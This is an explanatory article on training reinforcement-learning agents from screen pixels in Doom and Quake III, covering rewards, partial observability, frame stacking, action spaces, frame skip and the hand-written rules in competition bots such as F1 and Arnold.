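# Reinforcement learning from raw pixels in first-person shooters: observations, actions, rewards and the difficulty of inspecting what is learned

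## The first-person shooter as a learning problem

A first-person shooter is a video game that shows a three-dimensional world through the eyes of an armed character. The player steers the character, finds opponents and shoots them before they shoot back. Doom, released in 1993, made the genre popular. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually comes to favour behaviour that brings higher scores. Since 2016, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to play shooters from the screen image alone. For this purpose, a neural network is a long calculation containing many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts.

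### Observation, action, reward

The learning program is the agent, and the game is its environment. The game sends the agent an observation, which in a shooter is mainly the picture on the screen. The agent then takes an action, such as turning left or firing. The game moves forward a moment and sends back a new observation and a reward. The reward is a single number that the designer has tied to events in the game, for example +1 when an enemy dies and 0 otherwise. A training run repeats this cycle millions of times. The reward is needed only during training.

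Rewards give a learning program less information than most machine learning systems get. A program that learns to recognise cats usually has the correct answer attached to every training picture. An agent learning to play a shooter can't tell from a reward of +1 which of the preceding turns, steps and shots earned it, or from a reward of 0 what would have worked better.

The observation also omits much of the state, which is everything the game engine holds at a given moment, including the monster behind the agent and the ammunition in the next room. The agent has to act on the observation alone, even though one image can fit many states. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from several places in a building, each requiring a different action.

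Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *MAGIC* (2020), a paper on planning under this kind of uncertainty, writes the process as the usual tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ⟩. For Doom, the seven parts are as follows.

| Symbol | Name | In Doom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | states | every situation the engine can represent: positions, health, ammunition, rockets in flight |
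| A | actions | the key presses open to the agent |
| T(s, a, s′) | transition function | the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, which depends on the game's physics and on what the opponents do |
| R(s, a) | reward function | for example, 1 if the action kills an enemy |
| Ω | observations | every image the screen could show |
| O(a, s′, o) | observation function | the probability of image o after action a has led to state s′; in practice, the code that draws the picture |
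| γ | discount factor | how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay |

When the game already exists, its engine fixes most of the learning problem, including the transition function T and the observation function O. The agent never receives these as formulas and encounters their effects only by playing. The designer mostly chooses the action set A, the reward function R, the discount factor γ and the form in which the image reaches the network.

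### What the agent maximises

The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule that turns observations into action choices. The network's weights hold it. Often it yields probabilities, for instance 70% for firing and 10% for turning left. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counted for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

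Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 after a delay of fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen, so reaching it sooner is slightly better. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so the first of the several shots needed to kill a tough monster would have no value. A common rule of thumb puts the agent's effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which at γ = 0.99 is 100 steps, or roughly 17 seconds of play for an agent that makes about six decisions a second.

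Because the game and the policy both involve chance, the same situation can lead to different returns. The value function is the average:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | the state at time t is s], for an agent that follows policy π from there on.

A situation can have a high value even when the current reward is 0, as when an agent has a loaded gun and a wounded monster in its sights. In practice the network has to estimate value from observations, so two situations that look identical get the same estimate unless the agent has some form of memory. The return now is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step, or Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Many learning methods use this relation to correct the agent's estimates after every step instead of waiting for the game to end.

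### From pixels to a choice

The agent processes the image with a convolutional network. The network's first layer contains a set of filters, each a small grid of weights a few pixels wide. The network slides each filter across the whole picture, multiplies pixels by weights at every position and adds up the results. The output is a new picture, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A second layer slides its own filters over those maps, so it can respond to combinations of the first patterns, and the last layers reduce the result to a few output numbers. Training sets the filters' weights. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used first-layer filters of 8 by 8 pixels on a stack of four images, each 84 pixels square. One such filter needs 256 weights, while a single unit connected to every pixel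 would need 28,224. A filter that responds to a shape on the left of the screen will also respond to it on the right, so the network need not learn the shape twice.

### ViZDoom and the deathmatch

Most research on Doom uses ViZDoom, an open-source version of the game that a program can play. Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues described its first release in *ViZDoom* (2016). A few lines of code can start a game, fetch the screen image, send an action and read the reward. In the mode suited to learning, the engine waits for the agent's decision. Researchers can also write scenarios with their own maps, endings and rewards. The simplest scenario that Kempka and colleagues tested has one room, a monster that stands still, and three buttons (left, right and fire). The agent gets 101 points for killing the monster and loses 5 for each missed shot and 1 for each action.

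An ordinary computer-controlled opponent, or bot, in a shooter reads the map, the locations of objects and the positions of the other characters directly from the game's internal data, so it never has to find an enemy in a picture. In *ViZDoom Competitions*, Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018) call this a way to "cheat". Some earlier research on shooters used reinforcement learning, but Kempka and colleagues point out that the agents in those studies received the positions of walls, enemies and items. When one of an agent's inputs is "distance to nearest enemy", a person trying to understand the agent can at least see what information it has. A pixel agent receives only grey or coloured dots, with no entry for an enemy, and whatever stands for "enemy" inside the network took shape during training.

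ViZDoom can supply some of that internal data too, such as the distance to every visible point, labels for objects and a top-down map. Entrants to the competitions that Wydmuch and colleagues ran in 2016 and 2017 could use all of it to train their agents, but during matches the agents had only the screen, including its health and ammunition figures.

The contest was a deathmatch, in which every player fights all the others and returns to the map after dying. The score was the frag count, meaning kills minus suicides. A suicide is a death caused by the player's own actions, typically firing a rocket into a nearby wall. On the first track in 2016, the winning agent, F1, made 597 kills and 38 suicides, for 559 frags. The last-place agent made 149 kills and 727 suicides, for −578. Being killed by another player did not lower the score, so F1 won despite dying 413 times, while the runner-up, Arnold,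 died 217 times. A rule of +1 for each kill and −1 for each death would therefore give a different score from the frag count.

### A complete agent: Hafner's Doom player

*Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (Hafner, 2016), a bachelor's thesis from the same year, gives a small example of how these parts work together. It describes an agent trained on a ViZDoom task called DeathMatch, a slightly misleading name because the task has one agent and monsters but no rival players. The monsters appear in a large hall. Four small rooms open off the hall, two with health items and two with ammunition and better weapons than the starting pistol. The agent starts at a random spot in the hall, facing a random direction. An episode, or one run of the game, ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 time steps.

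Hafner took the smallest image ViZDoom offers, 160 by 120 pixels, shrank it to 80 by 60 and averaged the colours into grey. The network receives these images in stacks of six so that it can detect movement, and removing colour partly offsets the extra data. Hafner kept seven of the game's 43 possible inputs: attack, move left, move right, move forward, move backward, turn left and turn right. The agent cannot look up or down, so it does not have to learn to keep its view level. It receives a reward of +1 for each kill and no reward or penalty for anything else, including dying.

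Suppose the agent is in the hall, with one monster just left of the centre of the screen and another behind it. A single step then goes like this:

1. The engine's state contains both monsters, with their positions and remaining health. The engine draws six frames while the agent's previous action is still running, and only the first monster is in them.
2. The program shrinks the frames, turns them grey and scales every pixel to a number between 0 and 1. The observation is now 80 × 60 × 6 = 28,800 numbers. The agent's health is in there, but only as a few pixels of the display at the bottom of the screen.
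3. The network turns these into seven outputs, one for each action. Hafner trained two versions with different learning algorithms. In one, the outputs are estimates of the return after each action, and the program normally takes the highest; in the other they are probabilities. During training the first version also makes some random moves, so that it tries things it does not yet rate highly.
4. Say the choice is "attack". The engine holds that key down for the next six frames, about a sixth of a second at Doom's normal speed of 35 frames per second.
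5. The shot hits, but this kind of monster takes several. The reward is 0. Had the monster died, it would have been +1.
6. The learning algorithm uses the old observation, the action, the reward and the new stack of images to adjust the weights, and the next step begins.

Meanwhile the second monster has been firing at the agent's back. If the agent's health runs out, the reward for that step is still 0 and the episode ends. Death reduces the agent's total reward only because the agent misses the kills it would have made later. Agents trained this way learned to turn towards enemies and shoot, but they did not get high scores.

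Training the first version took a million such observations, or six million frames, which is about two days of continuous play at normal speed. Wydmuch and colleagues measured that ViZDoom can draw some 7,000 frames a second at this image size, so the game takes around a quarter of an hour to produce them all. Nearly all the remaining training time is spent on the network's computation.

### Why shooters

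The approach began with two-dimensional games. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks with the same architecture on seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The networks received the video image and, as their reward, the change in score, but had no access to the emulator's internal state. They beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

By 2016 the best agents outperformed people on average across Atari games, and Kempka and colleagues wanted a harder test with images closer to what a robot's camera picks up. They compared seven shooters and chose Doom, largely for practical reasons. Its code is open, it runs on almost anything, it looks acceptable at low resolution, and its fans had already written good tools for making maps. They reluctantly rejected Quake III Arena (1999) because it lacked scripting.

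In December 2016, Beattie, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind presented *DeepMind Lab*, a research platform built on the Quake III engine with their own scripting layer. They argued that robots are expensive and cannot run faster than real time, while a good enough simulation keeps much of the visual and physical richness of the real world. Most of their example levels involve fruit or mazes, but some are laser tag, close to the original game, with a reward of 1 for each bot the agent tags. In two of the laser tag levels, the bots' colours and textures change at random between episodes, so an agent cannot rely on learning, for example, that anything red is a target.

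Researchers still use ViZDoom a decade later, now also with far larger models pretrained on images and language. In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two such models by reinforcement learning in sixteen synthetic games, where the combat rewards include +1 for a kill or hit and −0.5 for taking damage. They then tested the models on ten ViZDoom maps not used in that training. The larger model had an average scaled return of 0.72, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier game-playing model in the comparison. In the synthetic games, the policy still works from screenshots, and the program computes the reward from game data that the policy never receives.

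## The screen image and the hidden state of the game

The engine holds the full state of a Doom match, but the agent receives only an observation of it. Hafner calls a game fully observable if the observation is always identical to the state. Doom does not meet this definition, because a monster behind the agent can cross the hall without changing any pixels on the screen. The state therefore can't be worked out from the screen image.

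### What one frame leaves out

Hafner lists several things that a single Doom frame does not contain, and it is easy to add to the list:

- Anything outside the field of view. This is 90 degrees wide on a 4:3 screen and 108 degrees on a 16:9 screen, according to Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built Arnold, the runner-up in the 2016 competition, and gave it the wider view, which still leaves 252 degrees uncovered.
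- Anything behind a wall.
- Distance. The picture is flat, so a small object nearby can cover the same pixels as a large one far away.
- Velocity. A still image fixes a rocket's place on the screen but not its speed.
- Whether things out of sight still exist. Another player may have taken the medikit in the next room a minute ago.
- The health and ammunition of opponents, which the game never displays.

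### Two states with the same image

Suppose the agent stands at a T-junction, facing a blank wall, with passages to the left and right. A second ago an opponent ran across its view and is now out of sight round the corner. The opponent went left in state A and right in state B. The agent's position, health and ammunition are the same in both states, so the two images are identical. Turning the way the opponent went leads to a kill and a reward of 1, while turning the other way gives a reward of 0.

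| | Turn left | Turn right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value in state A | 1 | 0 |
| True value in state B | 0 | 1 |
| Estimate from the image alone, if A and B are equally common | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A network that receives only this image must give the same two estimates in both states, and training pulls them towards the average. Whichever way the agent turns, it will be right half the time. If opponents at this junction go left in 70% of cases, the estimates become 0.7 and 0.3. The agent then turns left every time and is always wrong in state B. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that, in general, such an estimate can be arbitrarily bad.

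One earlier frame showing the opponent would resolve the ambiguity, but earlier frames don't help if a second opponent has walked up behind the agent without ever appearing on screen. A person might hear the second opponent, but agents in the first release of ViZDoom could not hear, according to Kempka and colleagues. Such an agent can learn at most how often opponents come from behind and whether looking round occasionally is worth the time.

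In practice, agents failed even in the easier case. Wydmuch and colleagues saw no sign of memory in the 2016 bots, which did not chase opponents that had left their field of view. Hafner's agents often turned from one enemy to another, then behaved as if the first did not exist and died when attacked from behind.

### From 230,400 numbers to 4,800

Before the image reaches the network, a program usually makes it much smaller. Kempka and colleagues give 320 by 240 pixels as the resolution Doom was designed for. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one frame holds 320 × 240 × 3 = 230,400 numbers. Hafner used grey images of 80 by 60 pixels, which hold 4,800 numbers each. This is one forty-eighth as many, because merging each 4 by 4 block of pixels into one divides the count by 16, and dropping colour divides it by 3.

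The reduction in size matters most for learning methods that store past frames and reuse them. Arnold's training kept the latest million frames. At one byte per number, a million full frames would take up 230 gigabytes, while a million small grey frames would take up 4.8 gigabytes.

Shrinking the image removes detail, and distant enemies are the first to become hard to make out. A figure 8 pixels wide and 16 tall in the full frame becomes 2 by 4, or eight grey dots. Aiming also becomes less precise, because with a 90-degree view each column of the small image covers a little over one degree, against 0.3 degrees in the original. Averaging the colours merges some that a player can easily tell apart. Pure red (255, 0, 0) and pure blue (0, 0, 255) both become a grey of 85. Kempka and colleagues kept the colour in a test where the agent had to collect medikits and avoid blue vials of poison.

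It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Hafner judged from human testing that the small grey images were still good enough for successful play. Lample and Chaplot found that grey images made their model faster but worse, and used colour in all their experiments. The F1 bot, which won the first track in 2016, kept the most detail. Wu and Tian (2017), in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*, had the game drawn at 640 by 480 and shrank each frame to a colour image of 120 by 120. They also cut out the centre of the frame and scaled it to 120 by 120, which preserved finer detail around the point of aim and, they reported, greatly improved the bot's accuracy. F1 received both images for each of four recent moments, a total of 8 × 120 × 120 × 3 = 345,600 numbers per decision, which is more than a full frame contains at Doom's original resolution.

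### Stacked frames and recurrent networks

The simplest way to supply some history is frame stacking, in which the network receives the last few images together. If an enemy covers column 40 in one frame and column 43 in the next, a filter with negative weights on the older image and positive weights on the newer one will respond to the movement. Hafner also tried giving the network the precomputed difference between successive images. This made no noticeable change to the agents, probably because a network with stacked frames can learn to subtract them itself. When the agent turns, the whole picture shifts, and the network has to separate an enemy's movement from the agent's own.

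A stack of frames covers a fixed span of time. Hafner's six consecutive frames cover about a sixth of a second, which is enough to show a rocket's direction but too short to help at the T-junction. In their medikit test, Kempka and colleagues used four images spaced further apart, which reached back just under a second. To cover ten seconds at six images a second, a stack would need 60 images, or 288,000 numbers even in greyscale at 80 by 60 pixels.

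A recurrent network avoids this by combining each new observation with an internal memory, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. The update is hₜ = LSTM(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), where oₜ is the new observation and hₜ is the updated memory. The network chooses its action from hₜ instead of from the image alone. The formula sets no limit on how old the information in hₜ can be.

Hausknecht and Stone compared the two methods on Atari games by taking a standard network with stacked frames and replacing one layer with an LSTM that received a single image per step. In their hardest test, a version of Pong, each screen went blank with probability one half, so the network had to infer the ball's position and speed from the remaining frames. The recurrent network learned to play it well, although no single image contains any information about speed. On nine ordinary games, the two designs did about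 equally well on average but differed widely on some games. The recurrent network scored 2,875 against 519 on Frostbite, but 3,269 against 6,923 on Beam Rider. When both were trained on normal screens and then tested on flickering ones, both got much worse, but the recurrent network kept more of its score. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence gives no systematic advantage in learning a game when both designs have the same length of history, but performs better if the observations later deteriorate.

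Those nine games suit frame stacking, because the last four frames contain nearly everything that matters. Doom has far more hidden state, so memory should help more there. However, *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes recurrent networks as hard to train, though more scalable than stacking, which it considers practical only for small observations and short histories. Training also tends to use short stretches of play. Arnold's fighting network was recurrent, and each update used four observations to fill the memory and the next five to correct the weights, about 1.3 seconds of the game. One of Hafner's two versions had an LSTM and updated its weights after every five observations, or 0.86 seconds. Such short stretches may partly explain why it, too, lost track of enemies once they had left the screen.

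The problem remained in 2026. *JAXenstein* (Tao and Konidaris, 2026) rebuilds several first-person tasks on the much simpler engine design of Wolfenstein 3D, a shooter from 1992. It draws the picture directly at 64 by 64 pixels, with no need for resizing, and runs about six times as fast as ViZDoom, or about three times as fast if ViZDoom's images aren't resized. However, its worlds are limited to flat square tiles without stairs, and so far have no enemies or shooting. Recurrent agents trained with three different exploration strategies all did poorly on the smallest maze taken from DeepMind Lab, where the goal never moves. Tao and Konidaris blame both memory and exploration, but the result can't separate the two because an agent that never finds the goal has no useful information to remember.

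### The F1 frame-order test

A network given stacked frames may ignore the older ones. To test whether the finished F1 bot used them, Wu and Tian changed its input. In one condition they filled all four slots with copies of the current frame, and in another they supplied the four real frames in reverse order. In each condition, the bot played 300 two-minute matches on the competition map and 300 on a simple square arena with four pillars, where its training had begun.

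| Input | Competition map: mean frags (lowest to highest) | Square arena: mean frags (lowest to highest) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 10.34 (5 to 17) | 25.17 (16 to 37) |
| Current frame duplicated | 8.50 (2 to 17) | 24.62 (10 to 37) |
| Order reversed | 2.39 (−2 to 9) | 9.89 (1 to 19) |

Wu and Tian conclude that the bot makes heavy use of motion. The test with duplicated frames, in which nothing appears to move, is the better guide to how much it does. The bot still made 82% of its normal frags on the competition map and 98% in the arena. On the competition map its score fell by 1.84 frags to 8.50, about the same drop as when Wu and Tian switched off a few hand-written rules that sped up its turning and freed it when it got stuck, which left it at 8.66. Even this drop may overstate the value of motion, since the bot had been trained on moving images and had no chance to adapt. A network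 trained on single frames from the start might score higher.

Reversing the frames reduced the bot's frags on the competition map by 77%. The reversal makes everything appear to move backwards, including the walls when the agent turns. It also puts the oldest image in the newest image's position in the input, so the bot aims with an out-of-date picture. Wu and Tian's pictures of the first-layer filters suggest that this position matters most, because the filters for the current frame are cleaner than those for the older ones. The test shows that F1's policy depends on the order of the frames and not on the latest image alone, but it does not show that motion accounts for three quarters of the bot's skill.

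### How raw the pixels are

Hardly any of these agents learn from what papers often call "raw pixels" in the strict sense, since a program first shrinks the image and sometimes removes the colour. The other information the agents receive, both while they play and during training, matters more.

| Agent | Image numbers per decision | Other information during play | Engine data used only in training |
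| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hafner | 28,800 | none | kills, for the reward |
| Kempka and colleagues, medikit test | 64,800 | health, time elapsed | items collected, for the reward |
| F1 (Wu and Tian) | 345,600 | health, ammunition | own position, for the reward |
| Arnold (Lample and Chaplot) | 19,440 | whether any ammunition is left | own position, for the reward; whether an enemy is visible |

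Health and ammunition already appear on the screen, so giving them to the network as numbers adds nothing that a person could not read there, though it spares the network from learning to read digits. The elapsed time in the medikit test does add information, because an ordinary player has no exact clock.

Arnold's enemy signal is the clearest case of privileged information, which is engine data that helps in training but is absent during play. Lample and Chaplot began with a plain recurrent network. In deathmatches it fired constantly and relied on enemies walking into the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition did not change this, and a large one produced agents that never fired. Lample and Chaplot suspected that the network could not recognise enemies, so they modified the engine to report whether an enemy was in view in each frame.

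Lample and Chaplot added a second output to the convolutional layers and trained it to predict the engine's report of whether an enemy was in the frame, while the main output learned to estimate returns. The network never received that report as an input. Errors in either output adjusted the same filters, so the filters had to pick out whatever distinguishes a frame with an enemy from one without. When Lample and Chaplot instead used a separate network for detection and fed its predictions to the LSTM, the agent did no better than the original, which suggests that the benefit came from sharing the filters.

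Detection accuracy reached about 90% within a few hours, while the complete agent took up to a week to train. The 90% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often an enemy is in view, since a detector that never detects an enemy would be 90% accurate if nine frames in ten contained none. With stacked frames instead of the recurrent design, accuracy never passed 70%, perhaps because the network then had to identify what was in the last image and ignore the others. After 65 hours, the best ratio of kills to deaths was above 4 with the signal and below 2 without it.

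During play, Arnold no longer receives the engine's report and uses its own prediction instead. If it predicts that no enemy is visible, or if it has run out of ammunition, a second network trained to explore chooses the next action. Arnold therefore plays from the screen, although it learned from more than the screen and the score. The extra training signal also makes the agent easier to understand, because one number inside the agent has a known meaning that an observer can compare with the screen. Such help is not essential, since F1 had no information about opponents in training and still beat Arnold.

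### Maps and labels as inputs

In *Playing Doom with SLAM-Augmented Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatti, Nardelli and colleagues (2016) added a map to the agent's input, which was filled in as the agent explored. Their system used simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robotics technique for working out where a camera is while building a model of its surroundings, together with a detector that found monsters, weapons and health packs in the image. It drew everything on a small overhead map, which the network received alongside the normal view.

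The agent received 1 point per kill, plus 0.01 for each point of health gained and minus 0.01 for each point lost. It averaged 3.45 with the screen alone, 6.91 when the reconstructed map was added, and 9.50 with a perfect map taken from the engine. A more advanced learning algorithm without any map scored 5.69. The agent still needed the normal view, since it scored only 3.16 with the perfect map alone. When Bhatti and colleagues added heavy noise to the map, most of the benefit disappeared and scores fell to between 2.94 and 3.92.

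A human player scored 45, so even the perfect map closed only about 15% of the gap. This may be partly because the map keeps walls after they leave the screen, but not enemies. Monsters move and items disappear, so the system plots only those currently in view. At the T-junction, the opponent would vanish from the map as soon as it left the screen. Even during play, the system uses more than the image, because it gets the distance to every visible point from the game engine. Bhatti and colleagues say that a program could estimate distances from the picture instead.

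Huang (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, tested an input closer to the original image. Semantic segmentation produces a mask that assigns every pixel to a class, here one of thirteen, such as wall, medikit or enemy player. Huang trained agents on one map with perfect masks from the engine. In the main tests, a separate network produced the masks from the colour image, so the agents needed no engine data during play. Each agent played 400 matches per map against eight of Doom's built-in bots.

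| Input | Mean frags, training map | Mean frags, unfamiliar open map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour image | 15.2 | 17.7 |
| Mask | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| Last four masks | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| Colour image and mask | 19.2 | 21.5 |

On the training map, the agent did as well with the mask alone as with the colour image, although the mask discards all shading and texture. The mask takes a third of the memory of the colour image, and less than 2% after simple compression. On the open map the agent did worse with the mask alone, partly because the masks there contained more errors. History helped most on a third map, full of corridors, where the agent scored 9.1 frags with single perfect masks and 10.9 with stacks of four. Changing the wall textures on the training map reduced the colour agent's frags by 11% and those of the agent with both inputs by 5%.

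Adding a mask to the colour image raised scores by about four frags a match on both maps in the table. This is surprising, because the segmentation network makes the mask from that same image, so the mask can't contain anything about the state of the game that the image lacks. Huang reports only the best agent found for each kind of input, so some of the difference may be luck in training. But four frags is a lot, and the most likely explanation is that the agent given only the colour image failed to extract information that was in its pixels.

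## The actions the agent can choose

The agent can choose only from the actions its designer has provided. In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) count 43 inputs in ViZDoom, of which 38 are buttons that are either pressed or released and five take a range of values, like the movement of a mouse. The buttons include attack, jump, crouch, reload, run and the weapon keys, and a player can hold down several at once.

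### Why designers remove actions

Each on-off button doubles the number of possible combinations. Of the 43 inputs, 38 are on-off buttons, which give 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, combinations before any mouse movement. At 7,000 frames a second, ViZDoom would need about 15 months to try each combination for a single frame, and the agent would have learned about only one situation. The simplest network design, with a separate output for each combination, would need 275 billion outputs.

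Many button combinations are pointless, such as moving left and right together, but an untrained agent has not learned to avoid them. When there are only a few buttons, a designer can leave these combinations in. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) describes Doom agents that could choose any combination of a few buttons and had to learn to ignore the contradictory ones.

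Most designers cut the list much further. The table includes IntelAct, the bot by Dosovitskiy and Koltun that won the second track of the 2016 competition. It has 256 choices, the number of possible combinations of eight on-off buttons.

| Agent | Choices at each decision | Some things it cannot choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hafner | 7: attack, move in four directions, turn left, turn right | look up or down; move and fire in the same step |
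| F1 | 6: the same without moving backward | look up or down; back away |
| Arnold, while exploring | 3: move forward, turn left, turn right | look up or down; back away; sidestep; fire |
| IntelAct | 256 combinations of buttons | look up or down |

Leaving out an action makes learning easier but limits what the agent can do. Lample and Chaplot found that Arnold usually had difficulty with stairs and changes of level because they had not trained it to look up and down. Leaving out other actions seems to have done little harm. *Arnold* (Chaplot and Lample, 2017), a short paper that accompanied a demonstration of the bot, reports that it learned to move backward when firing at a close target, to avoid dying in the blast of its own rocket. F1 could not move backward, yet it committed only about a third as many suicides as Arnold on the first track in 2016.

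Kanervisto and colleagues tested how the choice of available buttons affects an agent's performance. They trained agents on three Doom tasks: walking to an object, collecting medikits in a maze, and fighting monsters that died from a single shot. The smallest set of buttons was forward, turn left and, for the fighting task, attack. They then added turning right, moving backward and finally moving sideways, and trained each version ten times. On the two harder tasks, agents with more buttons did better.

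Extra actions can also slow learning. In Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional platform game, agents learned more slowly with every set of actions that allowed moving backward. Early in training an agent acts almost at random, so its forward and backward steps tend to cancel out. After 100 steps along a corridor, it will typically be about 10 steps from where it started, while an agent that can only move forward will be 100 steps away. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend starting with only the necessary actions and adding others once the agent can learn.

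Their Doom agents were least reliable when they could press only one button at a time, and some failed even to walk to an object. Hafner's agent and F1 had the same restriction, though F1 evidently played well despite it. Wu and Tian saw F1 slide around while shooting at an enemy, presumably by switching rapidly between moving and firing.

### Turning with a key or a mouse

A key turns the view at a fixed speed for as long as the player holds it down. A mouse-like input also specifies how far to turn, so a player with a mouse can turn quickly and still make a small correction to aim at something far away. In Hafner's description of ViZDoom, mouse-like inputs take values from −10 to 10, with 0 for no movement.

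Letting an agent turn by any amount makes learning harder. When Kanervisto and colleagues replaced the turn keys with a continuous mouse value, their agents learned only the simplest of the three Doom tasks. Results with continuous values depend heavily on the software. In a two-dimensional test, agents using them learned slowest with one software library but overtook agents using turn keys with another. The Doom agents used the second, more favourable library and still failed to learn the two harder tasks.

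The usual compromise is to offer a few fixed turn sizes. If the turns are too large, the agent can't aim precisely, and if they are too small, it needs many decisions to face an enemy behind it.

### Separate outputs and the Quake III agent

A designer can also keep many combinations without giving each its own output. Marvin, a bot that entered the 2017 Doom competition, had separate outputs for moving and aiming, and its aiming included up and down. The agent that Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained at DeepMind takes this further. It plays Capture the Flag in a modified Quake III Arena, where each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. Players "tag" opponents with a gadget, which sends them back to their base. At each decision the agent makes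 a choice in six groups:

| Group | Options | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn left or right | none, or 10 or 60 units in either direction | 5 |
| Look up or down | none, or 5 units in either direction | 3 |
| Sidestep | left, right, neither | 3 |
| Move | forward, backward, neither | 3 |
| Tag | yes, no | 2 |
| Jump | yes, no | 2 |

The agent chooses one option from each of six sets, which gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 540 combinations, but the network needs only 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 18 outputs to cover them. Earlier agents on the same platform typically had nine actions in total.

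Separate outputs have a drawback if the program makes each choice independently. Suppose an opponent is close, and the agent can keep it in view either by stepping left while turning right or by stepping right while turning left. A network with one output per combination can give each of these pairs a probability of 0.5. If independent outputs give each step and each turn a probability of 0.5, the agent steps and turns in the same direction half the time and may lose sight of its opponent. The agent can avoid this by learning to use only one of the two pairs, but this makes it more predictable. In the Doom experiments by Kanervisto and colleagues, separate outputs did as well as combined ones, so the drawback may rarely matter.

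Even with 540 combinations of actions, the Quake III agent has coarser control than a person with a mouse. Only 0.5% of its tags were at long range, compared with 17% for human players. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that the humans' finer control and sharper picture may explain the difference. The agent saw only 84 by 84 pixels, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from coarse control and how much from low resolution. The agent was still more accurate overall, succeeding in 80% of its attempts to tag, against 48% for people.

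### Frame skip

Doom runs at 35 frames a second, but most agents decide less often because they use frame skip, in which the program repeats the chosen action for several frames before the agent chooses again. Hafner's agent held each action for six frames, making 5.8 decisions a second. Lample and Chaplot chose a skip of four for Arnold. They define this as four skipped frames between the ones the agent sees, so each action lasts five frames and the agent makes 7 decisions a second. If the four includes the frame on which the agent decides, as in the experiments by Kanervisto and colleagues, the agent makes 8.75 decisions a second. The Quake III agent makes 15 decisions a second, and the game repeats each action four times.

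Skipping frames speeds up training because each pass through the network covers more of the game. It also extends how far ahead the agent effectively looks. A horizon of 100 decisions covers 2.9 seconds of play at 35 decisions a second but 14 seconds at 7. Wu and Tian add that a small skip makes successive training examples nearly identical, while a large skip leaves fewer examples. They chose a skip of three for F1.

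Having to hold each action for several frames makes aiming less precise. Suppose the turn key rotates the view by 2 degrees per frame, and a distant opponent, 2 degrees wide, is 4 degrees to the right of the crosshair. Two frames of turning would centre it. An agent that has to hold the key for five frames turns 10 degrees, which puts the opponent 6 degrees to the left. If it turns back, the opponent is again 4 degrees to the right. Unless one of them moves, the agent can keep turning back and forth without ever ending a turn on its target. A nearby opponent that fills 20 degrees of the view would stay in the line of fire throughout.

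Hafner similarly saw that the agents tended to aim past their enemies, alternating between left and right. Hafner suspected that the repeated actions were the cause but did not test this. The network may have had no action that would centre the target, but an observer might conclude that it could not tell where the enemy was.

### Hand-written rules

Some of a bot's actions may not come from its network. Programmers often add rules that change the network's choice before it reaches the game, or that press a key the network does not control. Wydmuch and colleagues' account of the two Doom competitions describes such rules in several of the best bots.

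| Bot | Hand-written behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| F1 (2016) | moving faster when not firing |
| IntelAct (2016) | choosing a weapon |
| Arnold (2016) | crouching constantly |
| Arnold2 and Arnold4 (2017) | running straight ahead after standing still for about a second; choosing a weapon |
| Marvin (2017) | aiming, whenever the network was unsure |
| YanShi (2017) | turning quickly to scan the surroundings; dodging; getting out of corners |

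When F1's network repeatedly chose to turn left, for example, a rule replaced the key press with a faster, mouse-like turn. In Wu and Tian's tests, this rule and those for freeing a stuck bot raised F1's mean score on the competition map by 19%, from 8.66 to 10.34 frags. The best match score fell from 18 to 17, but the worst rose from 1 to 5. This is consistent with the rules rescuing the bot from rare mishaps, although single best and worst matches are weak evidence.

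F1's network still decided when to turn, and the rule only made the turn faster, but Arnold's programmers fixed its crouching themselves. None of the bots in 2016 could aim up or down, so many of their shots missed a crouching opponent. Wydmuch and colleagues suspect that the other bots had also never met a crouching player in training. On the second track, Arnold died 5 times in two hours of play, while IntelAct died 83 times.

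Chaplot and Lample agree that crouching probably explains Arnold's high ratio of kills to deaths. They add that it slowed the bot, which made enemies harder to follow and aim at and reduced its frags. They don't mention that the crouching was hard-coded, and they go on to describe dodging rockets and avoiding lava as intelligent behaviour that Arnold had learned. A reader could easily but wrongly assume that the network had also discovered crouching, and perhaps even that it had worked out its opponents' weakness.

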